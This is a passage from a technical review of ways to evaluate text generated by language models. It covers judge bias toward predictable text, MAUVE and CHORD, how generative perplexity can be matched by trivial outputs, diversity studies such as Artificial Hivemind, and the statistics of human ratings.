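| OLMo-2, base | – | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2, example answers | −9.2% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2, ranked pairs | −7.0% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr, base | – | +0.024 |
| Zephyr, example answers | −24.9% | +0.023 |
| Zephyr, ranked pairs | −24.0% | +0.076 |

Training made the writing clearly more predictable but barely changed the judging. For an average pair, the OLMo-2 base model's slope shifts its choice by only about 2.3 percentage points. The data can't rule out that training added as much as 2.6 points for an average pair, enough to double this small lean, or about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

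This doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who asked whether post-trained judges favour predictable text, not whether post-training causes that preference. OLMo-2's base model already favoured predictable text, and it was the only judge whose slope clearly differed from zero.

Training did change how the judges answered when asked which story was "more creative". Both base models usually preferred an intact story to the same words in random order, but none of the trained versions did so reliably, and one Zephyr version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. All seven judges passed this test when asked which story was "better", so the slopes above use that wording. Even then, no judge could reliably tell when a story had been written for a different prompt.

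A larger problem is that every pair compared stories from two different training stages, so a judge that preferred the later stage's story for its polish would seem to prefer predictability. The researchers tried to make fairer pairs from a single Zephyr model. Asking it for an improbable story didn't make the result any less predictable. Raising the temperature or picking the less predictable of its ordinary stories did, but both methods produced some incoherent stories. The two authors read eight pairs blind, some of them chosen to be extreme, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge with the same preference might therefore be right about which story is better.

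### What likelihood adds to a human rating

A very low likelihood is a reasonable warning that a text is nonsense, but a good sentence with an unusual word can also have a very low likelihood, and a pointless copy may have a very high one. Likelihood is more informative alongside a rating. If headline C is rated 5 and has a probability of 1%, the headline is good but the model will seldom write it. Generative perplexity can't show how often the model will write a headline, because it is based on likelihood under another model and measures only how predictable the text is to that other model.

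HUSE can use likelihood in this way despite the likelihood trap because its nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't rely on likelier texts being better. It can attribute both gibberish and repetitive copies to the model while attributing texts of moderate likelihood to people, which a filter with a single cut-off can't do.

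## What can be measured when only samples are available?

Anyone who can prompt a model can collect its outputs, but the likelihoods that HUSE needs are often unavailable for closed models and for models that reason before answering. They are also often unavailable for diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and refine many tokens at once, because many routes lead to the same finished text. Researchers who study such models usually compare a collection of model outputs with a collection of human texts.

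Since whole texts hardly ever repeat, MAUVE, the best-known score of this kind, counts groups of similar texts.

### MAUVE, step by step

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed the score for open-ended writing such as stories and web articles. It has seven steps:

1. Collect human texts and outputs from the model. The original experiments used 5,000 outputs, each a prompt followed by its continuation.
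2. Run every text through GPT-2 Large and keep one embedding for the whole text.
3. Pool the embeddings and sort them into 500 clusters with k-means, a method that groups points around a chosen number of centres.
4. Find the share of human texts in each cluster, which gives a histogram P, and the share of model texts, which gives Q.
5. Mix the two histograms, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
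6. For each mixture, plot a point whose coordinates are exp(−5 · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−5 · KL(P‖R)).
7. Take the area under the curve through these points. It is 1 if the histograms are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/R(j)), summed over the clusters j. It grows when P has a large share of its texts in clusters where R has few. KL(Q‖R) is large when the model writes things that people don't, and KL(P‖R) is large when the model leaves out things that people write. P and Q are not compared directly because KL(P‖Q) is infinite if the model leaves even one human cluster empty, a weakness perplexity shares. R mixes both histograms, so the divergence from it stays finite. The factor of 5 only spreads the scores over a readable range.

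Suppose each of the four headlines forms its own cluster. At λ = 0.5, the mixture gives the headlines probabilities of 0.475, 0.265, 0.13 and 0.13. The two divergences are 0.236 and 0.152, which give the point (0.31, 0.47). The area under the curve over all values of λ is about 0.34 for the uneven model, compared with 0.07 for a model that writes only A and 1 for a model that matches the good writers. The uneven model could have perfect precision and recall, but its MAUVE score is lower because MAUVE depends on how often each headline appears.

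MAUVE depends heavily on the clustering, however. If A and C fell into one cluster and B and D into another, the uneven model's shares would be 0.71 and 0.29, against the writers' 0.5 and 0.5. Because MAUVE does not measure differences within a cluster, its score for the same outputs would then be about 0.97.

### How well MAUVE agrees with people

Pillutla and colleagues tested the score by having 214 crowdworkers compare continuations from eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. MAUVE's ranking of the eight had a correlation of 0.95 with the workers' ranking of how human-like the texts were. Text made by always choosing the most likely token, which tends to repeat itself, scored only 0.02, compared with 0.88 for plain sampling and 0.94 for nucleus sampling. The choice of embedding and the number of clusters hardly affected the ranking. With embeddings from another model, RoBERTa,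 the ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original one.

That stability doesn't extend to other conditions. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reused the same human comparisons but set up MAUVE differently. MAUVE's correlation with the ranking based on how human-like people judged the text to be was −0.21 with GPT-2 embeddings and 0.90 with embeddings from ELECTRA, another language model.

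They link the failure to text length. In a separate test, they cut texts from six generators to various lengths and scored them again. ELF-L, a diffusion-style model, had a MAUVE score of 0.80 on the first 128 tokens, the third highest of the six. On the first 512 tokens, it scored 0.06 and came last. GPT-2 Large rose from last place to fourth. Held-out human text stayed at 0.94 or 0.95.

Even human text scores below 1 against other human text, because two samples from the same source fill the clusters slightly differently. With about 500 texts in each sample, 0.95 is close to the best score a model can get. Before interpreting a model's score, an evaluator therefore needs to compare human text with human text at the same length and sample size.

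### CHORD, a score built to detect incoherence

Liu and colleagues propose a replacement called CHORD (Coherence-aware Hidden-state Open-generation Reference Distance). It differs from MAUVE in both the embedding and the comparison.

To embed a passage, a program inserts it into an unfinished sentence about what the passage means "in one word", considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. The program runs a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on this sentence and records the model's activations at the last token, without generating the missing word. The prompt causes the model to compress what it has computed about coherence into the activations at that token.

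CHORD then compares the two collections without clusters, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity of two human texts) + (average similarity of two model texts) − 2 × (average similarity of a human text and a model text).

Similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If identical headlines have a similarity of 1 and different headlines have a similarity of 0, the uneven model scores 0.25 + 0.57 − 0.50 = 0.32. A model that writes only A scores 0.75 and a perfect match scores 0, so lower is better.

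A useful metric should react more to damage than to harmless rewording. To test this, the researchers took 500 human passages and made several versions of each: a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and nine kinds of damage. The table shows how far each change moved the scores, in standard deviations of the ordinary variation between human samples. (The MAUVE columns use a related distance, calculated from the same histograms.)

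| Change to the passages | MAUVE, GPT-2 | MAUVE, ELECTRA | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Contradictions | 27.6 | 2.6 | 84.3 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 23.1 | 3.0 | 25.6 |
| Sentences reordered | 24.5 | 13.7 | 358 |
| Words shuffled | 1.1 | 72.5 | 740 |
| Sentences from other documents | 44.9 | 76.2 | 1,082 |

The values in each column can be interpreted only relative to that column's first row. With GPT-2 embeddings, MAUVE changed as much for a paraphrase as for a contradiction, and hardly changed when the words were in random order. With ELECTRA embeddings, it responded to random word order but still didn't separate contradictions from paraphrases. CHORD separated all nine kinds of damage from paraphrasing, though the margin for reversed causes was narrow compared with the rest.

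Most of the improvement comes from the embedding. GPT-2 embeddings combined with MMD detected only three of the nine kinds of damage, whereas CHORD's embeddings combined with MAUVE's clustering detected all nine. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* reached the same conclusion with different models. With the same embedding, four distance measures ranked the text generators almost identically, but changing the embedding moved one generator from second place to ninth. The distance measure mainly affects how many texts the evaluator needs, and MMD detected contradictions with fewer texts than MAUVE's clustering did.

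The paraphrase test is still needed with larger samples. With enough texts, even harmless rewording produces a statistically clear difference from the original human texts, so such a difference doesn't prove that a model writes worse.

### Where the two scores disagree

MAUVE and CHORD can lead to opposite conclusions about real generators. Liu and colleagues scored two GPT-2 models and four diffusion or related models, using ten sets of 500 texts from each model.

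| Source | MAUVE (higher is better) | CHORD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human text | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 19.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 28.4 |
| ELF-L | 0.09 | 51.2 |
| LangFlow | 0.65 | 52.6 |
| SEDD | 0.89 | 57.1 |
| MDLM | 0.87 | 58.0 |

MAUVE ranked SEDD and MDLM closest to human text, while CHORD ranked them last. A blind human evaluation and a language model that rated each text's coherence both supported CHORD's broad order of human text, then GPT-2, then the rest. The diffusion models' outputs changed topic more often, repeated themselves and had broken transitions between sentences.

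CHORD is probably the better guide to coherence, but its designers built it to measure that. In the earlier human comparisons, its correlation with how interesting people found the texts was 0.86, slightly below the 0.90 of a simpler MMD score with general-purpose embeddings. The nine damage tests changed passages one at a time, so they don't show how much CHORD's score changes when a model gives everyone the same good passage.

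Scores based on MMD are also insensitive to rare faults, as *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives from the formula. If a share ε of a model's outputs is bad and the rest match human text perfectly, the squared discrepancy is ε² times what it would be if every output were bad. With 1% bad outputs, that factor is one ten-thousandth, so someone filtering outputs for a rare but serious fault would get almost no warning from the population score.

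### Two cheap scores that three texts can match

Much research on diffusion models relies on a simpler measure, generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of a model's outputs under a separate, fixed language model, usually GPT-2 Large. Lower values mean more predictable text. Since a text that repeats one word is very predictable, researchers also report the entropy of the words within each text. In natural logarithms, this entropy is 0.69 for a text that uses two words equally often and 4.61 for one that uses a hundred equally often. Together, the two scores are supposed to favour fluent text and reveal repetition.

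*Open CDLM* proves that a model needs only three texts to match another model's perplexity and entropy scores. If all texts have the same length, each text is a point in a plane whose coordinates are its average loss per token under the scorer (the logarithm of its perplexity) and its word entropy. A model's two reported scores depend only on the average position of its texts. That average always lies inside a triangle, or on a line, whose corners are some of those texts. A model that produces only the corner texts, in the right proportions, therefore gets exactly the same two scores.

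For example, suppose a large and varied collection of texts has an average loss of 3.0, which is a generative perplexity of 20, and an average entropy of 4.3. Three of its texts have losses of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 and entropies of 4.0, 4.8 and 4.1. A model that writes only these three texts, equally often, has the same averages. Drawing more samples would only make the estimates of these averages more precise.

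Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) prove in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* that two texts are enough if the model only has to reach the best available trade-off. The best trade-offs lie on the edge of the region that the points enclose, and each stretch of edge has a text at either end. The proof covers any two scores given to outputs one at a time, including human ratings. It extends the argument about average ratings of the four headlines, where a single text could reach the maximum.

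*Open CDLM* also tried the idea on real web text, with 512 texts of 128 tokens in each collection.

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 26.0 | 4.28 | 0.960 |
| One selected text, 512 copies | 2.5 | 4.42 | 0.004 |
| 64 texts, eight copies each | 25.7 | 4.27 | 0.057 |
| 256 texts, two copies each | 25.9 | 4.27 | 0.887 |
| Real texts, each cut into four blocks and reordered | 49.6 | 4.28 | 0.954 |
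| Real texts with every space doubled | 14.3 | 3.19 | 0.073 |

On the two scores that take little compute, 512 copies of one well-chosen text do better than real writing. MAUVE detects the copies, but the last two rows again show that it depends on the embedding. It barely changed when the blocks were out of order, although generative perplexity detected this, and it fell sharply when the spaces were doubled, although every word stayed in place.

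MAUVE scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues found 0.87 for MDLM and 0.65 for LangFlow, while *Open CDLM* found 0.64 and 0.90, which reverses the order. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* reported nearly equal scores of 0.83 and 0.82. All three studies generated web-style text, but they differed in text length, sample size and other settings.

### Why generative perplexity rewards repetition

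Ordinary perplexity tests a model on fixed human texts, so the variety of those texts is the same for every model. Generative perplexity tests the model's own outputs, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* separates the resulting loss into two parts:

average loss of a whole text = H(G) + KL(G‖R).

G is the distribution of the model's texts, R is the scorer's distribution, and H(G) is the entropy of G, which measures how varied the texts are. A model can lower the total by bringing G closer to R or just by writing less varied texts. The total is lowest when the model always writes the text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability.

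The effect appears even when the scorer gives one of the four headlines only a slightly higher probability than the others. Suppose each headline is one token, and the scorer gives A a probability of 0.28 and the others 0.24 each. A model that copies the scorer's distribution exactly has a generative perplexity of 3.99. A model that writes only A has a better generative perplexity, 3.57.

The researchers built four generators that involve no training to find out how little a generator needs to score well. The simplest one cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text, beginning roughly with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". It produces the same output every time. Its generative perplexity was 19.6, better than all but one of the twelve trained generators, and its word entropy was 5.93, higher than the 5.48 of real text. But its MAUVE score was only 0.004.

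The problem also affects trained models. With more refinement steps, two of the diffusion models reached a lower generative perplexity than human text, but their outputs moved further from human text as measured by an embedding-based distance. One model's outputs became increasingly alike, and the other repeated itself more within each text.

One possible check measures entropy across outputs at each position, such as how varied their tenth tokens are. This entropy is zero for the cycling generator, but the check doesn't expose another of the four generators, which picks tokens at random for half a text and then repeats that half. The paper therefore recommends using several measures together, including one that doesn't use embeddings. That measure fits one compression program to human text and another to model text, then counts the extra bits each needs to encode the other's text. Even the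 sounder measures gave conflicting results for the trained generators, and four of those generators each came first on at least one measure.

### Counting the kinds of text in a group of eight

Amin and colleagues address the two-text problem by having a language model judge outputs in groups. Their method, GroupEval, gives the judge eight outputs from one generator in random order. The judge rates each on readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degenerate text, and marks corrupted or empty outputs as invalid. It also sorts the valid outputs into distinct kinds. Outputs are of different kinds if they differ in topic, purpose, genre or structure, but not if they differ only in wording or names.

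The quality score is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The diversity score for a group of n outputs, of which V are valid, is

diversity = 10 · (V/n) · (−Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log n,

where pₖ is the share of valid outputs that belong to kind k. In the table, letters stand for kinds and × for an invalid output.

| Group of eight | Diversity |
|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 0 |
| AAAAAAAB | 1.81 |
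| AAAABBBB | 3.33 |
| ABCD×××× | 3.33 |
| ABCDEFGH | 10 |

When the researchers made MDLM's sampling more cautious at 16 refinement steps, its word entropy fell from 5.79 to 5.35, which would normally suggest a loss of variety. But GroupEval's diversity score rose from 6.00 to 7.57, and its quality score rose from 3.85 to 4.36. Fewer outputs were invalid, and the valid ones covered more kinds. All five judges gave the more cautious sampler higher quality scores at each of four step counts, and they gave it higher diversity scores in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

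In another comparison, the model DiDi-Instruct had generative perplexities 1.5 to 4.7 times better than MDLM's at the same number of steps. But the main judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven of eight comparisons, with one tie, and its diversity higher in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole chunks of sensible prose, and repeated text is easy for a scorer to predict.

A group of eight outputs can reveal severe repetition but not much more. A model with 100 equally common kinds of output would average about 9.8, so having a thousand kinds would hardly raise its score. GroupEval also has no human reference, so a developer can't tell from a score of 7.57 whether people would have written more varied text. The rules for sorting outputs into kinds suit free-standing web text better than answers to one prompt. A judge following them might well put all four headlines for the same story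 into a single kind.

### Asking people how varied a set is

Most of these scores pool texts from many prompts, or from no prompt at all, so they can hide a lack of variety in a model's answers to a single prompt. For example, a model could memorise one randomly chosen human answer to each prompt and always give that answer. If the evaluator uses each prompt once, the model's collection is statistically the same as a human collection, and MAUVE can't distinguish them. The evaluator has to sample several responses to the same prompt to detect the missing answers.

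People can judge the variety of a set of samples directly. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested how well they do this by creating sets whose variety was known in advance. For each set, crowdworkers wrote several responses to one context. Their instructions were always to vary the wording, but to make the content varied in some sets and similar in others. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a similar set contained five versions of "Not much".

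Other workers then rated the variety of each set from 1 to 5. Their ratings separated the two types of set much better than any automatic metric did. Metrics that count different word sequences did poorly because both types of set used varied words. Metrics based on embeddings did better than those, but worse than the workers' ratings.

The word-counting metrics tracked sampling temperature well. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the wording of a model's outputs and has much less effect on their content. If a developer raises the temperature and sees more distinct phrases, the added variety may therefore be only paraphrase.

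Their pilot studies and main experiments also produced practical advice on collecting the ratings:

- Ask for one rating of the whole set, which works better than rating the similarity of every pair.
- Have raters score the quality of one response first and then tell them to ignore quality, because otherwise they mark down varied sets of poor responses.
- Have raters write a response of their own before they begin, to make sure they have read the context.
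- Show no more than ten responses, because larger sets are hard to judge.

The last point limits what the method can find. Ten headlines from the uneven model usually contain neither C nor D, so a rater would see only As and Bs and couldn't tell how rare the other headlines are. Raters also had trouble judging wording and content separately.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the most prominent study of variety among responses to the same prompt, *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from every model, with 25 models in the main results. They embedded the responses and, for each model and request, averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average exceeded 0.8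 in 79% of cases.

Different models also produced similar outputs, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When prompted for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same one word for word. Such overlap would make combining several models a less effective way to get more variety.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good but different answers to the same request would be. The researchers compared them with random pairs of responses to different requests, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. But two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a product description, even if both metaphors are original.

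For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* measured the similarity between responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, using either clustering or a language model to decide which ideas differed. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same request in a similar format.

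Some of it doesn't. Among all pairs of responses to the same request in the original study, the share above 0.8 was two to three times as high as among the different-idea pairs. That excess is consistent with real repetition of ideas. (It would be wrong to subtract 20% or 32% from 79%, since the larger figure counts averages over 1,225 pairs and the smaller ones count single pairs.)

### One river and many rare metaphors

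The two papers also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and plotted the responses in two dimensions. They described two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* repeated the request with 15 newer models, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. Dozens of other comparisons appeared rarely. In responses from 43 models that the original researchers supplied, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

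So the outputs did lack variety, but they did not form two clusters. Because there was no substantial second cluster, the problem was in one respect worse than described. The two-dimensional plot was misleading partly because two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between embeddings in the repeat study. The choice of topic also made the general problem look worse than it was, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that the critics had fixed before collecting any data.

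If models already produce the rare metaphors sometimes, a different prompt may be enough to make them more frequent, and the critique found that prompting reliably raised the measured variety. A different prompt might also be enough for the uneven model, which occasionally writes headlines C and D, but a model that can write only A would need retraining.

The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* weakens its claims on all three points. It now describes the random pairs as "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". It presents the two groups of metaphors as regions that stand out in a two-dimensional plot, and training as one part of a solution that also includes sampling methods. It still compares the 79% figure with random pairs.

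### Adding a human baseline

Neither study compares the models with people who answered the same requests, and the critique lists a matched set of human responses as a check still to be done. Yang and colleagues provide a human baseline for other tasks. Besides the Harry Potter stories, they tested lists of unusual uses for everyday objects and of words as different in meaning as possible. For each task, they measured the share of one group's answers that had a close match among the model's answers, and then the share that had one among the answers of a second, equally large group of people.

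| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Second group of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 21% | 50% | 89% |
| Words with different meanings | 22% | 55% | 89% |

The figures for models are averages over five open models. Higher temperature helped considerably here, but also produced more answers unlike any human one, especially for unusual uses. The models matched common human answers much more often than unusual ones. Even the pooled answers of several models matched fewer human answers than the single group of people did. This supports the claim that different models repeat each other's ideas, and adds the human comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked.

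The size of the gap depends on what counts as a close match. On the unusual uses task, the models' coverage was 21% of the human level under a strict definition and 60% under a loose one, averaged over both temperatures. Coverage stayed below the human level on all three tasks under every definition tested.

All five models are fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the study can't show how varied the leading models are on everyday requests. Parikh's census of one-word answers, which covered many more models, had a similar result. Models appear to repeat themselves more than people do on narrow creative tasks. Without human answers to the same hundred requests, we can't tell how much of the 79% reflects this repetition and how much reflects the ordinary similarity between answers to any one request.

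## How many human ratings does an average need, and how many does one item need?

Most of the scores described so far depend on human ratings, either directly, as HUSE does, or as the standard for testing an automatic metric. Ratings cost money, and people often disagree about the same text. A few hundred ratings spread over many texts can measure a system's average precisely because disagreements between raters cancel out, but each text's score can still be very uncertain because it rests on only a few ratings.

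### Two sources of variance

Chaganty and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the overall quality of news summaries from 1 to 3, and split the variance of the ratings into two parts. The item variance measures how much the summaries' true scores differ, where a summary's true score is the average that an unlimited number of raters would give it. The rater variance measures how far individual ratings of the same summary scatter around its true score. Both variances were 0.28.

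If n summaries each get one independent rating, the average has a standard error of √((0.28 + 0.28)/n). For 400 summaries this is 0.037, less than 2% of the two-point scale. But a single rating of one summary has a standard error of √0.28 = 0.53, about a quarter of the scale. The other 399 ratings barely reduce this error, because they are ratings of other summaries.

Reliability is the share of the variance in the items' scores that comes from real differences between them. If each item's score is the average of K ratings,

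reliability = item variance / (item variance + rater variance / K).

With equal variances this is K/(K + 1), so one rating gives a reliability of 0.5 and nine give 0.9. Reaching 0.9 for all 400 summaries would take 3,600 ratings.

Suppose two summaries truly differ by 0.2 points, and an evaluator wants that gap to be two standard errors wide. The difference between two averages of K ratings has a standard error of √(2 × 0.28/K), which falls to 0.1 when K is 56, so the evaluator needs 112 ratings to compare the two summaries. Comparing two systems that differ by 0.2 points across all the summaries they might write takes 112 summaries from each, with one rating apiece, for a total of 224 ratings, twice as many.

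The number of ratings an item needs also depends on what the raters judge. The last column below applies the reliability formula to the variances that Chaganty and colleagues measured on summaries.

| Raters' task | Rater variance | Item variance | Ratio | Ratings per item for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate fluency | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.23 | 12 |
| Rate lack of redundancy | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 6 |
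| Rate overall quality | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Edit the summary until it is good | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 4 |

In the last task, the score is the amount of editing. People agreed much better on this than on a rating, but an edit cost about $0.40 and a set of ratings about $0.15, so four edits cost slightly more than nine sets of ratings. An evaluator who switches from ratings to edits gets less noise but also measures something other than perceived quality.

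### More items or more raters?

With a fixed budget of B ratings, K for each item, the variance of the average is

(K × item variance + rater variance) / B.

This is lowest when K is 1, so someone who only wants an average should use each rating on a different item. The table gives an example with 400 ratings of summary quality.

| Summaries | Ratings of each | Standard error of the average | Standard error for one summary | Reliability |
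|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.059 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.088 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

These figures assume that every rating is independent, as if a new person gave each one. In practice the same people rate many items, and some are stricter than others. Suppose differences in strictness make up 0.05 of the rater variance of 0.28, and five people share the 400 summaries equally. The standard error of the average is then 0.106, nearly three times the figure in the table, and rating more summaries with the same five people would barely reduce it. With fifty people it would be 0.048. (If the same people rate two systems, their strictness mostly cancels out of the comparison.)

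Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters for statistical tests. They used datasets that record who gave each rating, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all labelled for safety, and 107,620 social media comments labelled for toxicity in batches of 20. From these they simulated two models that predict people's labels. Both drew their labels from real human responses, but the second had 30% of its labels altered at random. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a test could detect that the second model was worse.

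Ignoring who gave each rating made the tests look more powerful than they were. On the toxicity data, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but the test needed 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch of comments together with its own raters. On the safety data, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045.

The best number of ratings per item varied greatly. The figures below account for the raters' habits. "Accuracy" compares the most common label for each item, while "distribution" compares the shares of people who chose each label.

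| Data | Comparison | Smallest sufficient budget | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Accuracy | 5,000 | 40 |
| Safety | Distribution | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity | Accuracy | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity | Distribution | 1,000 | 20 |

Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, as do two other 2026 studies they summarise. One of those two found that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was usually enough, provided each item had more than ten. An average still needs only one rating per item, but the models in these studies have to reproduce how people respond to each item, and a single rating can't show how a group divides. When only the most common toxicity label mattered, one rating per item was again the best choice. The numbers are approximate because the researchers tested totals in large steps and had to draw repeatedly on the same limited pool of raters.

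### Noise and taste

An average of nine ratings is reliable only in that nine other people would probably give a similar average. How well that average describes the text depends on why people disagree.

Some disagreement between raters is noise. A rater clicks carelessly, misreads the instructions or can't decide between 2 and 3, and might answer differently an hour later. More raters average this out, and a better rating form can prevent some of it. Chaganty and colleagues found that raters disagreed more on a five-level scale than on a three-level one, and that requiring them to edit the summary made their ratings more consistent.

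Other disagreement is a real difference of taste or interpretation. Suppose half of all readers love a headline with a pun and rate it 3, the other half hate it and rate it 1, and everyone rates a plain headline 2. Both headlines have a true score of 2, and averaging a thousand ratings of each would only confirm that they are equal. An evaluator who kept the individual ratings would also see clearly that readers divide over the pun. Pandita and colleagues note that datasets usually combine three to five ratings into one label before publication, which discards this information.

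One way to separate noise from taste is to have the same people rate the same texts again after a while. The disagreement between raters is mostly noise if one person's two ratings differ as much as two people's ratings do, and mostly taste if each person repeats the earlier rating. If it is mostly taste, the evaluator has to decide whose taste matters. The rater variance of 0.28 includes both noise and taste, so we can't tell from it how much a better rating form could remove.

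### Asking about the system instead of the text

Even with unlimited ratings, the system with the higher average may not be the one that people prefer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, make this argument using utility theory, the branch of economics that describes preferences with numbers. Ranking systems by average rating assumes that a rating measures how much a text is worth to the rater, and that people prefer whichever system has the higher average worth. They give four reasons to doubt this:

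- The steps on the scale may be unequal. Someone may think that moving from 1 to 2 is a bigger improvement than moving from 2 to 3, but an average treats the two as the same.
- Rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose raters round up to the next whole number. If system X writes only texts worth 3.0, its average rating is 3. If half of system Y's texts are worth 3.1 and half 2.5, they are worth less on average (2.8), but their ratings of 4 and 3 average 3.5.
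- One kind of failure may outweigh everything else. A company may refuse to use any chatbot that sometimes produces offensive text, however good its other replies are, whereas an average counts a rare insult as a small loss.
- People use the scale differently. One rater's scores may run from 0 to 10 and another's from 90 to 100, so the same number means different things.

An evaluator of translations can reduce the last problem by showing every rater the same examples of a perfect and a worthless translation. This doesn't work for stories because stories can be excellent in too many ways.

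Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore ask raters about the systems directly. Each rater reads several outputs from both systems and answers "what is the % chance that system X is a better writer than system Y?" The evaluator averages the answers and tests whether the result differs from 50%. To filter out people who don't understand probability, the evaluator can also ask for the chance that Y is better than X, and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.

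The researchers tested the method with 90 crowdworkers, who each read five stories by people and five by each of four sizes of GPT-3, from Ada, the smallest, to Davinci, the largest. The workers also rated every story from 1 to 5. The researchers expected the workers to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, to prefer human stories to Ada's, and to have no preference between human stories and Davinci's.

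| First and second system | Expected to be better | Average stated chance that the first is better | First system's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, human | Human | 42% | −0.82 |
| Babbage, Ada | Babbage | 69% | +0.64 |
| Curie, Babbage | Curie | 63% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci, Curie | Davinci | 58% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Human, Davinci | Neither | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

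By Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's count, the new question gave all five expected results and the ratings only two. That count overstates the evidence against ratings, which put the right system ahead in all four comparisons with an expected winner and failed in two of them only because the lead wasn't statistically significant. The third failure was on an expectation taken from an earlier study, and these readers may really have preferred Davinci's stories. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also rule out a lack of statistical power, because they calculated that every test was almost certain to detect a difference as large as the one observed, but this is hard to reconcile with two observed differences that weren't significant.

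The stated chance measures how sure people are, not how much better a system is, so a tiny but obvious advantage could score close to 100%. It also depends on how much people have read. In a similar test with images, raters were overconfident after seeing one example from each system, and the researchers recommend at least four.

Someone who reads a set of outputs could notice repetition, which ratings of single texts can't reveal. But each system's five stories answered five different prompts, so nobody could see whether a model would write the same story twice for one prompt.

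### Using a cheap score to save ratings

An automatic metric is easy to run on every output. Even a biased metric can show whether the outputs that people rated were unusually good or bad. Suppose people rate 100 summaries chosen at random, and the metric's average is higher on those 100 than on the whole collection. The sample was probably a little better than the collection, so the evaluator should lower the sample's average human rating slightly when estimating the collection's average. Statisticians call this method control variates.

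Let y be one person's rating of an output and m the metric's score, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the outputs. The estimate is

average of (y − αm) over the rated outputs.

Because m averages 0 over the whole collection, subtracting αm doesn't change what the estimate is aiming at, whatever the value of α. It does change the variance. If σ² is the item variance, τ² the rater variance and r the metric's correlation with the true scores, each term has a variance of

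σ² + τ² − 2αrσ + α².

This is smallest when α = rσ, where it equals σ²(1 − r²) + τ². Without the metric it would be σ² + τ². Dividing the second by the first, and writing g for τ²/σ², gives the factor by which the metric multiplies the value of each rating:

(1 + g) / (1 − r² + g).

The share of ratings saved is therefore r²/(1 + g). Chaganty and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using the same ratings and metric has a lower worst-case variance.

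For the summaries, g is 1. At that value, a metric with a correlation of 0.31, the figure for ROUGE-L on one question-answering system, would reduce the number of ratings needed by about 5%, and a perfect metric would reduce it by only half.

| Correlation of the metric | No rater disagreement (g = 0) | Editing (g = 0.36) | Overall quality (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 47% | 32% |
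| 1 | 100% | 74% | 50% |

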